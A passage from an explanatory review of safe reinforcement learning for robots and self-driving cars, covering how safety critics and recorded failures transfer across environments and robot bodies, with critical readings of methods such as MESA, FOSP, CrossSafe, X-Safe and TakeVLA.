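The critic then trains briefly on a small dataset from the new environment. A recovery policy trains on the same data, and the agent begins its task using Recovery RL's switching rule. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning during the task.

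Luo and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In two navigation tasks, they varied how the agent's movements responded to its commands. In a pole-balancing task, the source environments had poles between 0.4 and 0.8 units long, and the new pole was 1 unit long. In the last two tasks, one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot, the robot lost power in a different joint in each environment. The agent could not observe any of these changes directly. The table gives approximate amounts of data.

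| Task | Source environments | Violations among transitions, each source | Violations among transitions, new environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 680 of 10,000 | 15 of 100 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 1,200 of 10,000 | 36 of 200 |
| Pole balancing | 20 | 4,500 of 20,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Two-legged runner | 4 | 14,000 of 400,000 | 2,400 of 40,000 |
| Four-legged runner | 3 | 113,000 of 400,000 | 11,200 of 40,000 |

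Luo and colleagues report that MESA reduced violations by up to half without hurting task performance. The advantage was clearest for the two robots with a dead joint. In pole balancing, MESA did about as well as the other methods, and in navigation it was only slightly safer than a critic trained on the pooled data. CARL, an earlier method, did best on the first navigation task. Luo and colleagues suspect that pooling works well enough in navigation because avoiding a wall takes much the same behaviour even when the agent's movements respond differently. Losing a joint changes which movements end in a fall, so a critic trained on pooled data from several robots doesn't fit any of them well.

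The runner with partly weakened joints is a harder test. Its joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power, whereas all the source robots had lost a joint completely. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and did better at running.

But with MESA, the new robot still fails while collecting data. In the main tests, its small dataset came from random actions in the new environment and contained violations in every case, including thousands of unsafe steps for the runners. (Episodes continued after a violation, so one fall could produce many unsafe steps.) For the two-legged runner, a quarter of the data (10,000 transitions, or ten episodes) was enough, but performance dropped noticeably with an eighth or a sixteenth. A robot whose joint has just failed can't get this data from accident logs, because it has none for its new condition.

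### Why continuing the training can go wrong

Fine-tuning means adapting a pretrained agent by continuing to train it in the new setting. After fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues' CPQ agent stayed too cautious and did worse than an agent trained from scratch.

They tested how well a pretrained critic ranks actions by cost, comparing its ranking with the true one using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. On a simulated driving task, the correlation was −0.43 for situations from the dataset, meaning the critic tended to rate high-cost actions as safer than low-cost ones. Retraining on the same data without CPQ's penalty raised the correlation to 0.49, but it reached only 0.13 for random situations, many of them unfamiliar.

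The right weight for the danger penalty can also change when training moves online. On one task, offline training with another method settled on a weight of about 1,500, but the agent needed only about 0.65 when it continued online. Chen and colleagues' system therefore adjusts the weight quickly as costs rise and fall. Direct fine-tuning can also make an agent unsafe. On a running task, the fine-tuned agent had a cost of 180 after 800 updates, nine times the limit.

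Other recent studies found that pretrained skill can disappear just as quickly. In *ADEPT* (2026), a policy for turning objects in a robot hand went from strong performance to 0% success within a few updates. The remedy involved retraining the critic first, then changing the policy only in small steps. *ANCHOR* (2026) similarly keeps the policy close to its pretrained version at first and gradually loosens that constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pretrained on 64 tasks gave a head start on new scenes and objects, but after one more round it fell behind a critic trained from scratch. These studies dealt with task success, not danger, but a safety critic is the same kind of network and is probably vulnerable too.

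*SLowRL* (2026) counted falls, collisions and similar mechanical failures while a deliberately fragile walking policy continued to learn. When training could change the whole network, the robot failed an average of 14.25 times while learning to trot, or 7.5 times with added safety mechanisms. SLowRL, which confines the changes to a small set of extra parameters, had no failures. In a jumping task, the paper's table lists averages of 69 failures for whole-network training, 17.5 with the added safety mechanisms, and 2 for SLowRL, but its text gives 27 for the second figure and zero failures for SLowRL throughout. With either set of figures, limiting how much the policy could change prevented more failures than the added safety mechanisms did alone.

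### Keeping the old policy beside the new one

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, handle the transition by never changing the pretrained policy at all. They first train a policy, critics and a world model on recorded safe and unsafe episodes. When the robot meets a new task, they freeze this policy and train a second one beside it. At every step each policy $k$ proposes an action $a_k$, and the system picks one with probability

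$$P(k)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{Q(s,a_k)}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a_k)}{C_{\max}}\right]\right).$$

The bracket contains the expected reward minus the expected cost, each divided by its largest possible value, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the difference matters. Early on, the frozen policy provides sensible proposals while the new policy is still poor. But the formula only favors one proposal over the other, so the robot can still carry out the riskier one.

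In simulation, FOSP learned from recordings of five camera-based navigation tasks and then practised the tasks. Its final average cost was 0.54 per episode, compared with 0.91 for a version of Recovery RL that also used a world model, and it earned more than twice the reward. Recordings of mostly safe episodes led to an aggressive policy that often broke the constraints, while mostly unsafe ones made the policy too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to a world model that predicts costs badly when it has seen too few safe or too few unsafe episodes.

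The researchers also tested FOSP on a physical Franka arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. An operator recorded 200 episodes by remote control, 50 of which included a collision. The researchers then changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles, and let the robot continue learning for 40 trials on each new task. They tested the arm 20 times on each task before, during and after this training. Across the three tasks, it hit an obstacle in 32 of 60 attempts before training, 25 of 60 during it and 14 of 60 afterwards. Successes rose from 18 before training to 35 afterwards.

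The robot learned to avoid unfamiliar obstacles from a modest amount of practice. But it still hit something in nearly a quarter of its attempts, and it had many collisions while adapting, so Cao and colleagues are too generous in describing the tasks as safely completed. The obstacles were small blocks on a table. Before fine-tuning, even after learning from 50 recorded collisions with familiar objects, the arm hit changed objects more than half the time.

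### Physical robots and imperfect simulators

FOSP's recordings came from the same arm that used them. If the failures happen in a simulator, the dynamics also change when the robot is deployed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that a policy can still complete its task after this move but lose its safety margin. For example, it may put objects in the right place but press too hard, or its safety system may step in too late.

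One common defence is to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during simulated training, so that the policy doesn't rely on one exact set of values. *SPiDR* (2025) aims for a policy that stays within its cost limit as soon as it leaves the simulator, without any failures in the new environment. It reports safe transfer to a physical Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In a simulated race-car task where the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, it was the only method tested that met the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead starts with a policy trained under the wrong dynamics and lets the agent keep learning under the true ones. In one of its tests, a remote-controlled race car learned on the physical track.

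These studies mostly transfer a cautious policy rather than a record of failures, so they suggest an alternative to MESA's small dataset. They don't show that a danger model learned from simulated crashes gives correct warnings on a physical machine. Li and colleagues did use a danger model on a physical arm, but it learned from failures recorded on that same arm.

A change in dynamics can reduce a policy's safety margin. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), researchers moved a drone policy from its training simulator to a more realistic one with a different low-level flight controller. Over 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle grew from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. They suggest making the obstacles larger during training to allow for the difference. The physical drone then repeated ten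 of these flights without entering any obstacle, but ten collision-free flights rule out only collision rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

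## Does it still work on a robot with a different body?

Suppose two vehicles travel at 10 metres per second toward an obstacle 10 metres ahead. One can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the other at only 4. Their stopping distances, from the formula $v^2/2b$, are

$$\frac{10^2}{2\times 8}=6.25\text{ m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10^2}{2\times 4}=12.5\text{ m}.$$

If both vehicles brake 10 metres from the obstacle, the first stops with 3.75 metres to spare and the second hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. Braking at 10 metres is therefore correctly labelled as safe in a recording of the first vehicle and as a crash in a recording of the second.

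The lesson that there is an obstacle ahead to avoid applies to both vehicles, but the action differs because the second vehicle has to brake earlier or steer around it. As with the mixed recordings from good and worn brakes, a danger model that couldn't distinguish the vehicles might learn a compromise, such as a braking rate of 6, which gives a stopping distance of 8.3 metres. Its warning would come 2 metres too early for the first vehicle and 4 metres too late for the second.

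A new body can also change the set of actions a robot can take. For example, a recording from an arm with six joints contains no commands for a seventh joint. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper by Grid Robotics, suggests that a higher-level strategy, such as looking in the drawer before the cabinet, may still carry over if it suits the new robot's abilities.

### Describing a robot link by link

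*CrossSafe*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, trains one safety critic for several two-armed robots. Many policies that control more than one kind of robot specify only the gripper's movement and leave each robot to compute its own joint movements. A gripper movement that swings one robot's elbow clear of a box may swing another's into it, so CrossSafe describes the whole arm.

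The description has one entry for each moving link (a rigid segment of the arm) and one for each gripper. Each entry combines the output of a pretrained network with 16 numbers that give the link's position, orientation, speed and rotation, its place in the chain, the arm it belongs to, and how far the gripper is open. CrossSafe divides each position by the arm's reach, so a half-extended short arm resembles a half-extended long one. It leaves out joint angles because their zero point and positive direction differ between robots.

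Actual distances still matter, so another part of the network compares each link with the objects in view. It divides the camera images into patches, estimates each patch's 3D position, and uses the patch's distance and direction from each link. The same network weights process every link, so the model can accept arms with different numbers of joints.

To judge an action, the critic estimates how each link would move and gives link $i$ a score $Q_i$. It then combines the scores as

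$$Q=-T\log\sum_i e^{-Q_i/T},\qquad T=0.4.$$

Here high scores mean safety, and low scores count most in the sum, so a single badly placed elbow can make a movement unacceptable. The result also depends slightly on the number of links. If every link has the same score, the result is 1.06 below that score with 14 links and 1.11 below it with 16. A robot with more links can therefore be rated slightly more dangerous for no physical reason.

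CrossSafe trains the critic with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, using the distance between the robot and the obstacle as the safety margin. If an action scores below zero, a safe policy takes over and chooses how much to change each joint's angle. All the robots share the critic and this policy. CrossSafe sets the discount factor to 0.9, and at that value the equation can rate an unavoidable collision as safe, as in the earlier wall example. This may explain some of the collisions the filter missed.

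### Training on four robots and testing on the fifth

The researchers tested *CrossSafe* in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator with five robots. Four have six joints in each arm, and the fifth, Franka-Panda, has seven. The tasks were putting bread in a basket, putting a container on a plate, stacking two blocks, serving a burger and fries, and stacking two bowls. In each scene, the researchers placed a drink carton between the object and its destination. An ordinary motion planner controlled the arms without any information about the carton, so the arms often hit it.

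They trained five versions of the filter, each on four of the robots, and tested each version on the remaining robot. Training began with 20 recorded episodes, some with collisions, for each combination of robot and task. The four robots then kept practising in the simulator. Each test used 50 episodes per task. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed the task. An episode can count towards both.

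| Robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, robot in training | Collisions, robot left out | Success, no filter | Success, robot in training | Success, robot left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
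| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 23.7 | 29.4 |

On a robot it had not trained on, the filter reduced collisions from 64.1% of episodes to 49.8%, and task success barely changed. Collisions were also gentler, as the average contact force in episodes with a collision works out to about 207 newtons, compared with 280 without the filter. Some knowledge of danger therefore carried over to the new body, but the robot still hit the carton in about half of its attempts.

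The averages combine very different results for individual robots. Piper collided more often with the filter than without it. Aloha-AgileX had by far the fewest collisions when it was in the training set, but it completed only 2.2% of its tasks, so the filter reduced collisions mostly by preventing the robot from doing its work. ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG collided less when left out of training than when included. Each left-out result comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs may be as large as some of the effects in the table.

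The researchers regard Franka-Panda as the clearest test, because the safe policy trained only on arms with six joints and then had to control arms with seven. The collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4%, or 14 fewer collisions in 250 episodes. The design can therefore handle an extra joint, but it gave little protection.

Training on more robots seems to help somewhat. Robots collided in 54.4% of episodes with filters trained on one other robot, and in 49.8% with filters trained on four others. Three robots did better with the four-robot filters, but Piper and Aloha-AgileX each did worse by about 10 percentage points. The four-robot filters also began with 400 recorded episodes instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

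The researchers also tested versions without the extra numbers about each link, without the distances and directions, and without both. With both removed, collisions on a left-out robot rose only from 49.8% to 51.5%, and task success rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. On robots in the training set, this simpler version was better on both measures. The main evidence for the additions comes from Franka-Panda, where only the full system reduced collisions. The three reduced versions raised them to between 66.4% and 79.2%.

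These tests used only simulated robots, and the filter would be too slow for a physical one at the same command rate. The simulated arms received a new command every 40 milliseconds, but a full pass through the networks took 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used. A simulator can pause during that time, but a physical arm would keep moving.

### Was the fifth robot really new?

*CrossSafe* describes its result as zero-shot, meaning that the filter had no training on the robot it was tested on. This is true of the critic and the safe policy, but both get their input from a pretrained encoder taken from HoloBrain-0, a vision-language-action model made by Horizon Robotics. The encoder is a network that converts camera images and the robot's configuration into numbers, and its weights stayed fixed while the filter trained.

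*HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the robots in the model's pretraining data. They include two-armed versions of Piper, Franka, UR5 and ARX, recorded in the same simulator that CrossSafe used. The list doesn't name Aloha-AgileX, but CrossSafe started from a version of HoloBrain-0 with further training for RoboTwin 2.0, so Aloha-AgileX may not have been new to the encoder either.

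At least four of the five tests therefore show that a critic can use an existing description of a robot for which it has no safety data, which is a narrower result than transfer to an unfamiliar robot. The seventh joint, for instance, was new to the safe policy but not to the encoder, whose training included many recordings of Franka arms. CrossSafe acknowledges that the encoder's training data may have included the left-out robots. The carton and the five tasks were also the same in training and testing.

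It is hard to tell how much this earlier exposure helped. Piper supplied about 46% of HoloBrain-0's pretraining mixture, far more than any other robot, yet it was the only one that collided more often with the filter than without it when left out of the filter's training. Familiarity to the encoder therefore did not guarantee protection. A better test would use a robot absent from every stage of training, and CrossSafe's results don't show how well the filter would work on one.

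### The argument for separate limits

In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues argued that robots should share predictions but not safety limits. All three authors work for Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology and disclose that their design overlaps with an industrial product concept, so they may have a commercial interest in it.

They first separate knowledge about the environment from knowledge about a robot's own body. A door swings the same way whichever robot opens it, so robots can pool what they learn about doors. Stopping distance, joint limits and the steepest passable slope differ from robot to robot. A model that learns these from pooled data can predict a compromise, such as the 8.3-metre stopping distance that was wrong for both vehicles.

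They also reject simply giving predicted collisions a very large penalty. If the model mistakenly gives a dangerous action a collision probability close to zero, even a large penalty has little effect, and the action can still rank highest. A fixed rule that rejects the action works no matter how confident the model is.

The system generates up to 16 candidate actions. A shared learned model predicts the next two seconds of each and ranks them by expected progress and risk. Eight fixed checks, written for the particular robot, then remove candidates that would cause a collision, exceed a joint or speed limit, make the robot unstable, or break another rule. One check requires that the robot can still brake to a stop after the action. The model can affect which of the remaining actions the robot takes, but it can't override the checks. If no candidate passes, the robot stops, backs up, looks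 for new actions or calls a person.

The separation also makes the checks fast. On the robot's own computer, they took 14 milliseconds, while the whole decision took 590. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 14 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and almost 6 metres in 590.

A fixed check relies on accurate numbers for the robot. If engineers enter a braking rate of 8 and a heavy load reduces it to 4, the check will approve the 10-metre gap and the vehicle will crash. Zhong and colleagues exclude such unmodelled loads from their guarantee, along with obstacles that the sensors miss and people who step into the robot's path after the check.

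They tested the system on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per configuration. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original policy | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| With fixed checks | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| With learned ranking | 59 | 9 | 10 |
| With both | 62 | 3 | 9 |

The fixed checks accounted for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the learned ranking lowered the collision rate only from 4% to 3%, which could be due to chance, but it raised the success rate by 7 percentage points and halved the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck. The full system's success rate was 3 points higher than that of ranking alone, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was not statistically significant.

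Recorded failures still contributed to the ranking. When the researchers removed failed episodes from its training data, success fell by 4 points and collisions rose by 3. This suggests that a robot's own limits can determine which actions are allowed, while other agents' failures help it choose well among them.

The paper's other main safety claim is harder to accept. Zhong and colleagues report that their model missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a simpler predictor, when both had thresholds set to catch 90% on validation data. Random guessing, with its threshold set the same way, missed 88%, but it should have missed only about 10% on similar data. The paper attributes the variation to separate validation and test data, which doesn't plausibly explain so large a gap.

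Zhong and colleagues did not test transfer between bodies. They planned an experiment with data from several robots but did not run it. Their results support combining a learned ranking with fixed checks, but don't show that separate limits work better than a shared critic. That claim still rests on engineering principles. CrossSafe's high collision rates are consistent with it, but the two studies used different tasks and obstacles, so their percentages aren't comparable.

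### Recomputing safety from the robot's shape

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safe region from the robot's geometry each time the robot moves, so engineers don't have to write every limit by hand or learn it from crashes. An earlier version of the paper called the method Any-Body Guard.

X-Safe uses a simulator that contains the robot's shape and the positions of nearby objects. It samples 1,024 combinations of joint angles from a region around the current ones and checks which would cause a collision. It then cuts away the parts of the region that contain collisions and draws new samples from the rest. It repeats this up to 12 times, stopping when the remaining region passes a statistical test. If the safe region is narrow in the direction of the proposed movement, X-Safe shortens the movement in proportion. If the region never passes the test, the arm moves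 toward the region's centre.

X-Safe needs no recorded failures and no training. To use it on a new arm, engineers supply the standard file that describes the arm's links and joints, and they may adjust the largest permitted step. Nothing is transferred from another robot, because X-Safe works out the answer afresh for each body.

Beaudin and colleagues first tested X-Safe on a simulated Franka arm that moved a can between cluttered bins. Without a safeguard, the policy succeeded in 73.3% of episodes and was in collision for 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66.4% of episodes and was in collision for 0.04% of time steps according to the paper's table, or 0.02% according to its text. With RAIL, an earlier safeguard, it succeeded in 53.2% of episodes and was in collision for 0.8% of time steps.

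These rates are per step, so they can't be compared with CrossSafe's, which are per episode. Episodes with X-Safe lasted 1,057 steps on average, so a rate of 0.04% means about 0.4 colliding steps per episode. That could come from one long contact in each of a few episodes, or from a single one-step contact in two out of five.

On a physical xArm7, the researchers placed an obstacle in the usual path of a policy trained without one. The arm hit something in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of the 25 runs with it. With X-Safe, the success rate fell from 52% to 44%, partly because the policy kept pushing the arm toward the obstacle while X-Safe pushed it away, and successful runs took nearly twice as long. With only 25 runs, the true collision rate with X-Safe could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. In another 20 runs, the system estimated the obstacle's position from a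 camera, and the arm again hit nothing.

The measured results are stronger evidence than the method's formal guarantee. X-Safe aims to ensure, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of the region it accepts is in collision. According to the condition in the paper, with a natural logarithm, this requires

$$\frac{2\ln(1/0.005)}{0.02\times 0.5^2}\approx 2{,}120$$

samples, about twice as many as the experiments used. The guarantee also describes the region as a whole, and a policy may tend to choose the dangerous part of it.

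EmbodiSteer, another method from 2026, works while a diffusion policy is still refining its movement. According to *CrossSafe*, it calculates at each refinement step how close the robot's whole body would come to a collision and corrects the movement. X-Safe instead shortens an action after the policy has proposed it in full. Both methods use the receiving robot's own geometry, so neither can inherit a mistaken limit from another robot.

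CrossSafe learns a shared critic because these methods repeat the calculation for every robot and transfer no safety knowledge between them. That seems a minor drawback if the only danger is a collision with a stationary object of known shape. A learned critic has a clearer advantage when no accurate model of the scene is available, because CrossSafe judges the obstacle from camera images with depth.

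Checking only geometry also misses some dangers. X-Safe checks whether the arm's next position is free of collisions but does not model momentum, so its result would be the same for the two vehicles at the start of this section if they had the same shape. Ignoring momentum is reasonable for a slow arm but not for a fast vehicle, which is why Zhong and colleagues include a stopping-distance check. Beaudin and colleagues say that moving obstacles such as people, and failures such as spilled liquid, need further work.

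### Can one arm's mistakes help another recover?

Many failures involve no forbidden collision, such as when an arm closes its gripper beside a cube or stops halfway through a task. A map of obstacles doesn't show these mistakes, so recorded failures could be more useful. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to notice such failures on one arm and tested it on another.

They produced the failures in a simulator by shifting or rotating the gripper's target during a Franka arm's planned movements, or by making the arm pause. If the task then failed, they looked for a movement that would bring the arm back toward the correct path. They replayed the episode with this correction and kept the correction only if the task succeeded. This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks, which were picking up a cube, pushing a cube and stacking cubes.

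The researchers used these data to train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Every ten steps, the model checked recent camera images for signs of failure and, if it found any, gave the arm a correction. On the Franka arm, it raised the average success rates of three robot policies by 4.0, 8.0 and 22.6 percentage points, with the weakest policy gaining the most.

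The transfer test used the same failure model on an xArm 6, an arm absent from the model's failure data. The policy controlling the xArm had trained on 1,000 successful xArm episodes for each task, so only the failure model had to transfer. Success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%. The policy already succeeded in every attempt at the other two tasks, so those tasks could show only that the model did no harm.

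The evidence for transfer comes from one simulated task. The main Franka tests used 75 runs across three tasks, an average of 25 per task. If the xArm test also used 25 runs, the improvement amounts to 5 extra successes, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not separately report how often the model recognised failures on the xArm, so it is unclear whether it detected them correctly or simply gave helpful nudges.

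Lin and colleagues argue that the failures they study don't depend on the particular robot. This is plausible for a misplaced gripper, because a gripper 3 centimetres to the left of a cube has to move 3 centimetres to the right on either arm. The model's corrections are changes in the gripper's position and angle, which each arm converts into its own joint movements. But the corrections don't specify where the elbow goes, and differences in elbow position between bodies are what CrossSafe was designed to handle. An arm could follow the correction exactly, pick up the cube, and hit something with its elbow on the way.

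## What do driving systems learn from crash reports and driver takeovers?

Road traffic already provides many examples of other agents' failures. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects written accounts of crashes in which the source agent is a human driver. Self-driving cars also record the moments when their human supervisors take the controls because they expect trouble. In these takeovers, the source agent is usually an earlier version of the receiving agent. Neither the crash reports nor the takeover records come with the labelled transitions that a safety critic needs.

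### Why a crash report is hard to learn from

NHTSA's accounts describe crashes from an outside observer's view, using labels such as "V1" and "V2" for the vehicles and compass directions for their movements. For example, V1 might be travelling east and turn left into the path of V2. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Case for Negative Data* that such reports lack the first-person camera and sensor data that a self-driving car works with. Public driving datasets include detailed sensor data, but only from safe driving.

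The account of V1's turn doesn't give the distance to V2 one second earlier, or how hard either car could brake. It also covers only one outcome. If V1 had waited two seconds, V2 might have passed safely, or a third car might have hit V1 from behind. Because the archive contains only crashes, it can't show how often drivers make the same turn without hitting anything.

Engineers can rebuild a crash in a simulator, but they have to invent the missing details, and Patrikar and colleagues question whether the result is realistic enough to support a safety claim. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues note in *DRARL* (2025) that when a simulator replays the other vehicles' movements, those vehicles can't react to the learner, so it may learn a response to one exact trajectory and become more dangerous. Some researchers use crash data only for testing, as in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human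 crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). Others collect crashes inside a simulator, as in the CARLA-Collide dataset from *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Those crashes come with full sensor data, but they show a simulated driver's mistakes.

### Using crash reports as precedents

Patrikar and colleagues keep the reports as text, so they don't need a simulator. A language model rewrites each account from one driver's viewpoint, changing "V1" to "ego vehicle" (the car whose decision is in question) and compass directions to relative ones. It then sorts the account into fixed entries for the road layout, the ego vehicle and its action, the other road users and their actions, and whether a collision followed. The researchers convert ordinary driving from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, into a similar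 format by generating captions from its video.

When the system has to judge a proposed action, it describes the current scene in this format and looks for similar cases. A separate network $\phi$ turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the current scene $G_q$ and a stored case $G$ is

$$S(G_q,G)=\sum_{t} w_t \max_{v,u}\,\cos\big(\phi(v),\phi(u)\big),$$

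where $v$ and $u$ are entries of type $t$ in the two cases, and $w_t$ sets how much that type counts. A proposed left turn should therefore retrieve cases in which someone turned left on a similar road, some of which ended in a crash.

GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, receives the retrieved cases with the camera image and labels the action. "Unsafe" means a likely collision, rule violation or hazardous interaction. "Safe" means legal and physically safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, such as stopping on an empty road. "Reasonable" means safe and likely to be chosen.

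In a more elaborate version, the model also proposes alternative actions, retrieves cases for each, and compares them before it labels the original action. The retrieved cases partly make up for the missing counterfactual by showing what happened to other drivers who chose differently in similar situations, but they don't show what would have happened in the recorded crash.

The researchers tested the system on 1,275 pairs of a nuScenes scene and an action, with 425 in each class according to human annotators. The table shows recall, the percentage of each class that the model labels correctly.

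| Information given to the model | Recall, reasonable actions | Recall, unsafe actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scene only | 24 | 72 |
| Scene and similar safe driving | 27 | 68 |
| Scene, similar safe driving and crash reports | 53 | 50 |

The rise from 24% to 53% means the model recognised about 225 of the 425 reasonable actions, up from about 102. Nearly all the gain came from the crash reports. Without them, the model often labelled ordinary assertive driving as dangerous. Patrikar and colleagues argue that the model needs real crashes to learn the limits of acceptable driving.

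But the model also missed more unsafe actions when it had crash reports, failing to flag half of them, compared with 28% when it had only the scene. It labelled 36% of them as reasonable, although comparing alternatives reduced this to 24%. Patrikar and colleagues found that many errors occurred when no retrieved report closely matched the scene. They suggest that the model treated the absence of a similar crash as weak evidence of safety, which is another case of the coverage problem. They used only 1,400 reports and expect a larger collection to help, but no one has yet shown that it does. As tested, the system would miss too many dangers to be a useful safety filter.

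The system also uses no reinforcement learning. Retrieval changes the information GPT-4o receives when it makes a decision, but doesn't change the model. No car acted on the labels, so the experiment measured agreement with annotators, not a reduction in crashes. Patrikar and colleagues say the full system may be too slow to use while driving and recommend it for reviewing a driving policy offline.

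### TakeVLA: learning from simulated takeovers

A takeover gives engineers much of what a crash report lacks, because the car's sensors record the seconds before it and the person's response demonstrates an alternative action. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TakeVLA, a training method built around takeover records, but both the driving and the takeovers took place in the CARLA simulator. The expert that took over was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact information about every road user.

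The researchers began with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that generates a short sentence about what to do, then a matching path and speed. A second driving system, PDM-Lite, took over when SimLingo failed for half a second to slow down behind another vehicle, when a collision was less than a second away at current speeds, or when the car was stuck in heavy traffic. PDM-Lite drove for 2.5 seconds each time, and the researchers saved this period and the second before it.

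In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate the expert's driving and a more urgent version of its instructions. For example, "Decelerate to stay behind" a vehicle became "Stop now to avoid a collision". During the last second before the takeover, there was no expert driving to copy, so the model learned only the warning. Gao and colleagues expected the earlier warning to produce earlier braking, because the model's movements depend on its words. About 80% of the training examples still came from the original data. Training on takeover data alone gave the worst performance of all the mixtures the researchers tried.

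The second stage was reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The model generated eight possible responses to each situation, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward at each simulated step was

$$r=-d-30\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the expert's path and the last term subtracts 30 if the car overlaps another road user. A response could therefore differ from the expert's, but it lost reward for doing so.

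*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes their aim as improving closed-loop behaviour rather than fitting recorded data more closely. In a closed-loop test, the car's own actions determine what it encounters next. Gao and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, using 220 simulated routes that were not used in the takeover training. The table shows the results as components are added one at a time. A route is successful if the car completes it on time without a violation, and the driving score combines progress with rule-keeping. Time to collision is how long the car would take to reach a road user ahead at current speeds.

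| Training | Driving score | Successful routes (%) | Average time to collision (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84 | 7.23 |
| With takeover data | 86.22 | 68.52 | 7.56 |
| With urgent instructions | 86.73 | 68.04 | 7.53 |
| With the second before takeover | 87.25 | 68.35 | 7.99 |
| With reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81 | 8.16 |
| After three rounds of the full method | 89.72 | 73.73 | 8.08 |

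Most of the first round's gain in successful routes came from ordinary takeover data. Reinforcement learning and the warnings before the takeover mainly increased the time to collision. When the researchers removed the collision penalty from the reward, the time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds, lower than before reinforcement learning. Imitating a safe driver's path more closely evidently did not preserve the safety margin.

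After three rounds, about 20 more of the 220 routes were successful. This is a substantial improvement in simulation, but neither route success nor average time to collision measures collisions alone. A car can fail a route by running out of time, and the average time to collision can rise even if the few closest encounters stay as close.

Time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the expert had information that the model's single front camera couldn't provide. For example, if the expert brakes for a cyclist behind a parked van, the recording shows only an empty road and a sudden stop. The source and receiving agents here drive the same car but can observe different things.

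### What a takeover proves

Gao and colleagues knew exactly why each simulated takeover happened, information that recordings from real roads don't include. *TakeAD* (2025), an earlier method that also used PDM-Lite, made its record even cleaner by discarding cases in which the expert crashed, left the route or got stuck.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead of the better-braking car from the previous section, which needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The car could continue at that speed for almost 1.4 seconds and still stop in time, but a cautious supervisor takes over at once and stops it safely. The log records a pedestrian, a takeover and a safe stop, whether the car was about to brake or had failed to detect the pedestrian. The car's planned path offers some evidence of what it would have done, but a typical system replaces its plan many times a second.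 Any claim that the takeover prevented a crash is therefore an estimate.

Many takeovers have little to do with crashes. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed takeovers of production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8%, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. A supervisor may take over only because the car is about to miss its exit, so if engineers labelled every takeover as dangerous, a safety critic could learn to treat missing an exit as a hazard.

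Zhou and colleagues try to separate failures of the driving policy from casual takeovers. They train a prediction model on the policy's past experience and use it to check whether another road user did something unusual before the takeover. If a cyclist shot across a junction and the model gave that movement a very low probability, the system treats the movement as the reason for the takeover. If the system finds nothing unusual, it discards the takeover as casual.

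When the system finds a reason for the takeover, it rebuilds the scene for reinforcement learning. In some training episodes the cyclist repeats the unusual movement, and in others the cyclist reacts to the car, so the policy doesn't memorise one sequence. Zhou and colleagues drew their cases from 2,843 takeovers during road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, and rebuilt representative ones in CARLA. They report that the policy learned to handle both the original and similar cases without becoming too cautious.

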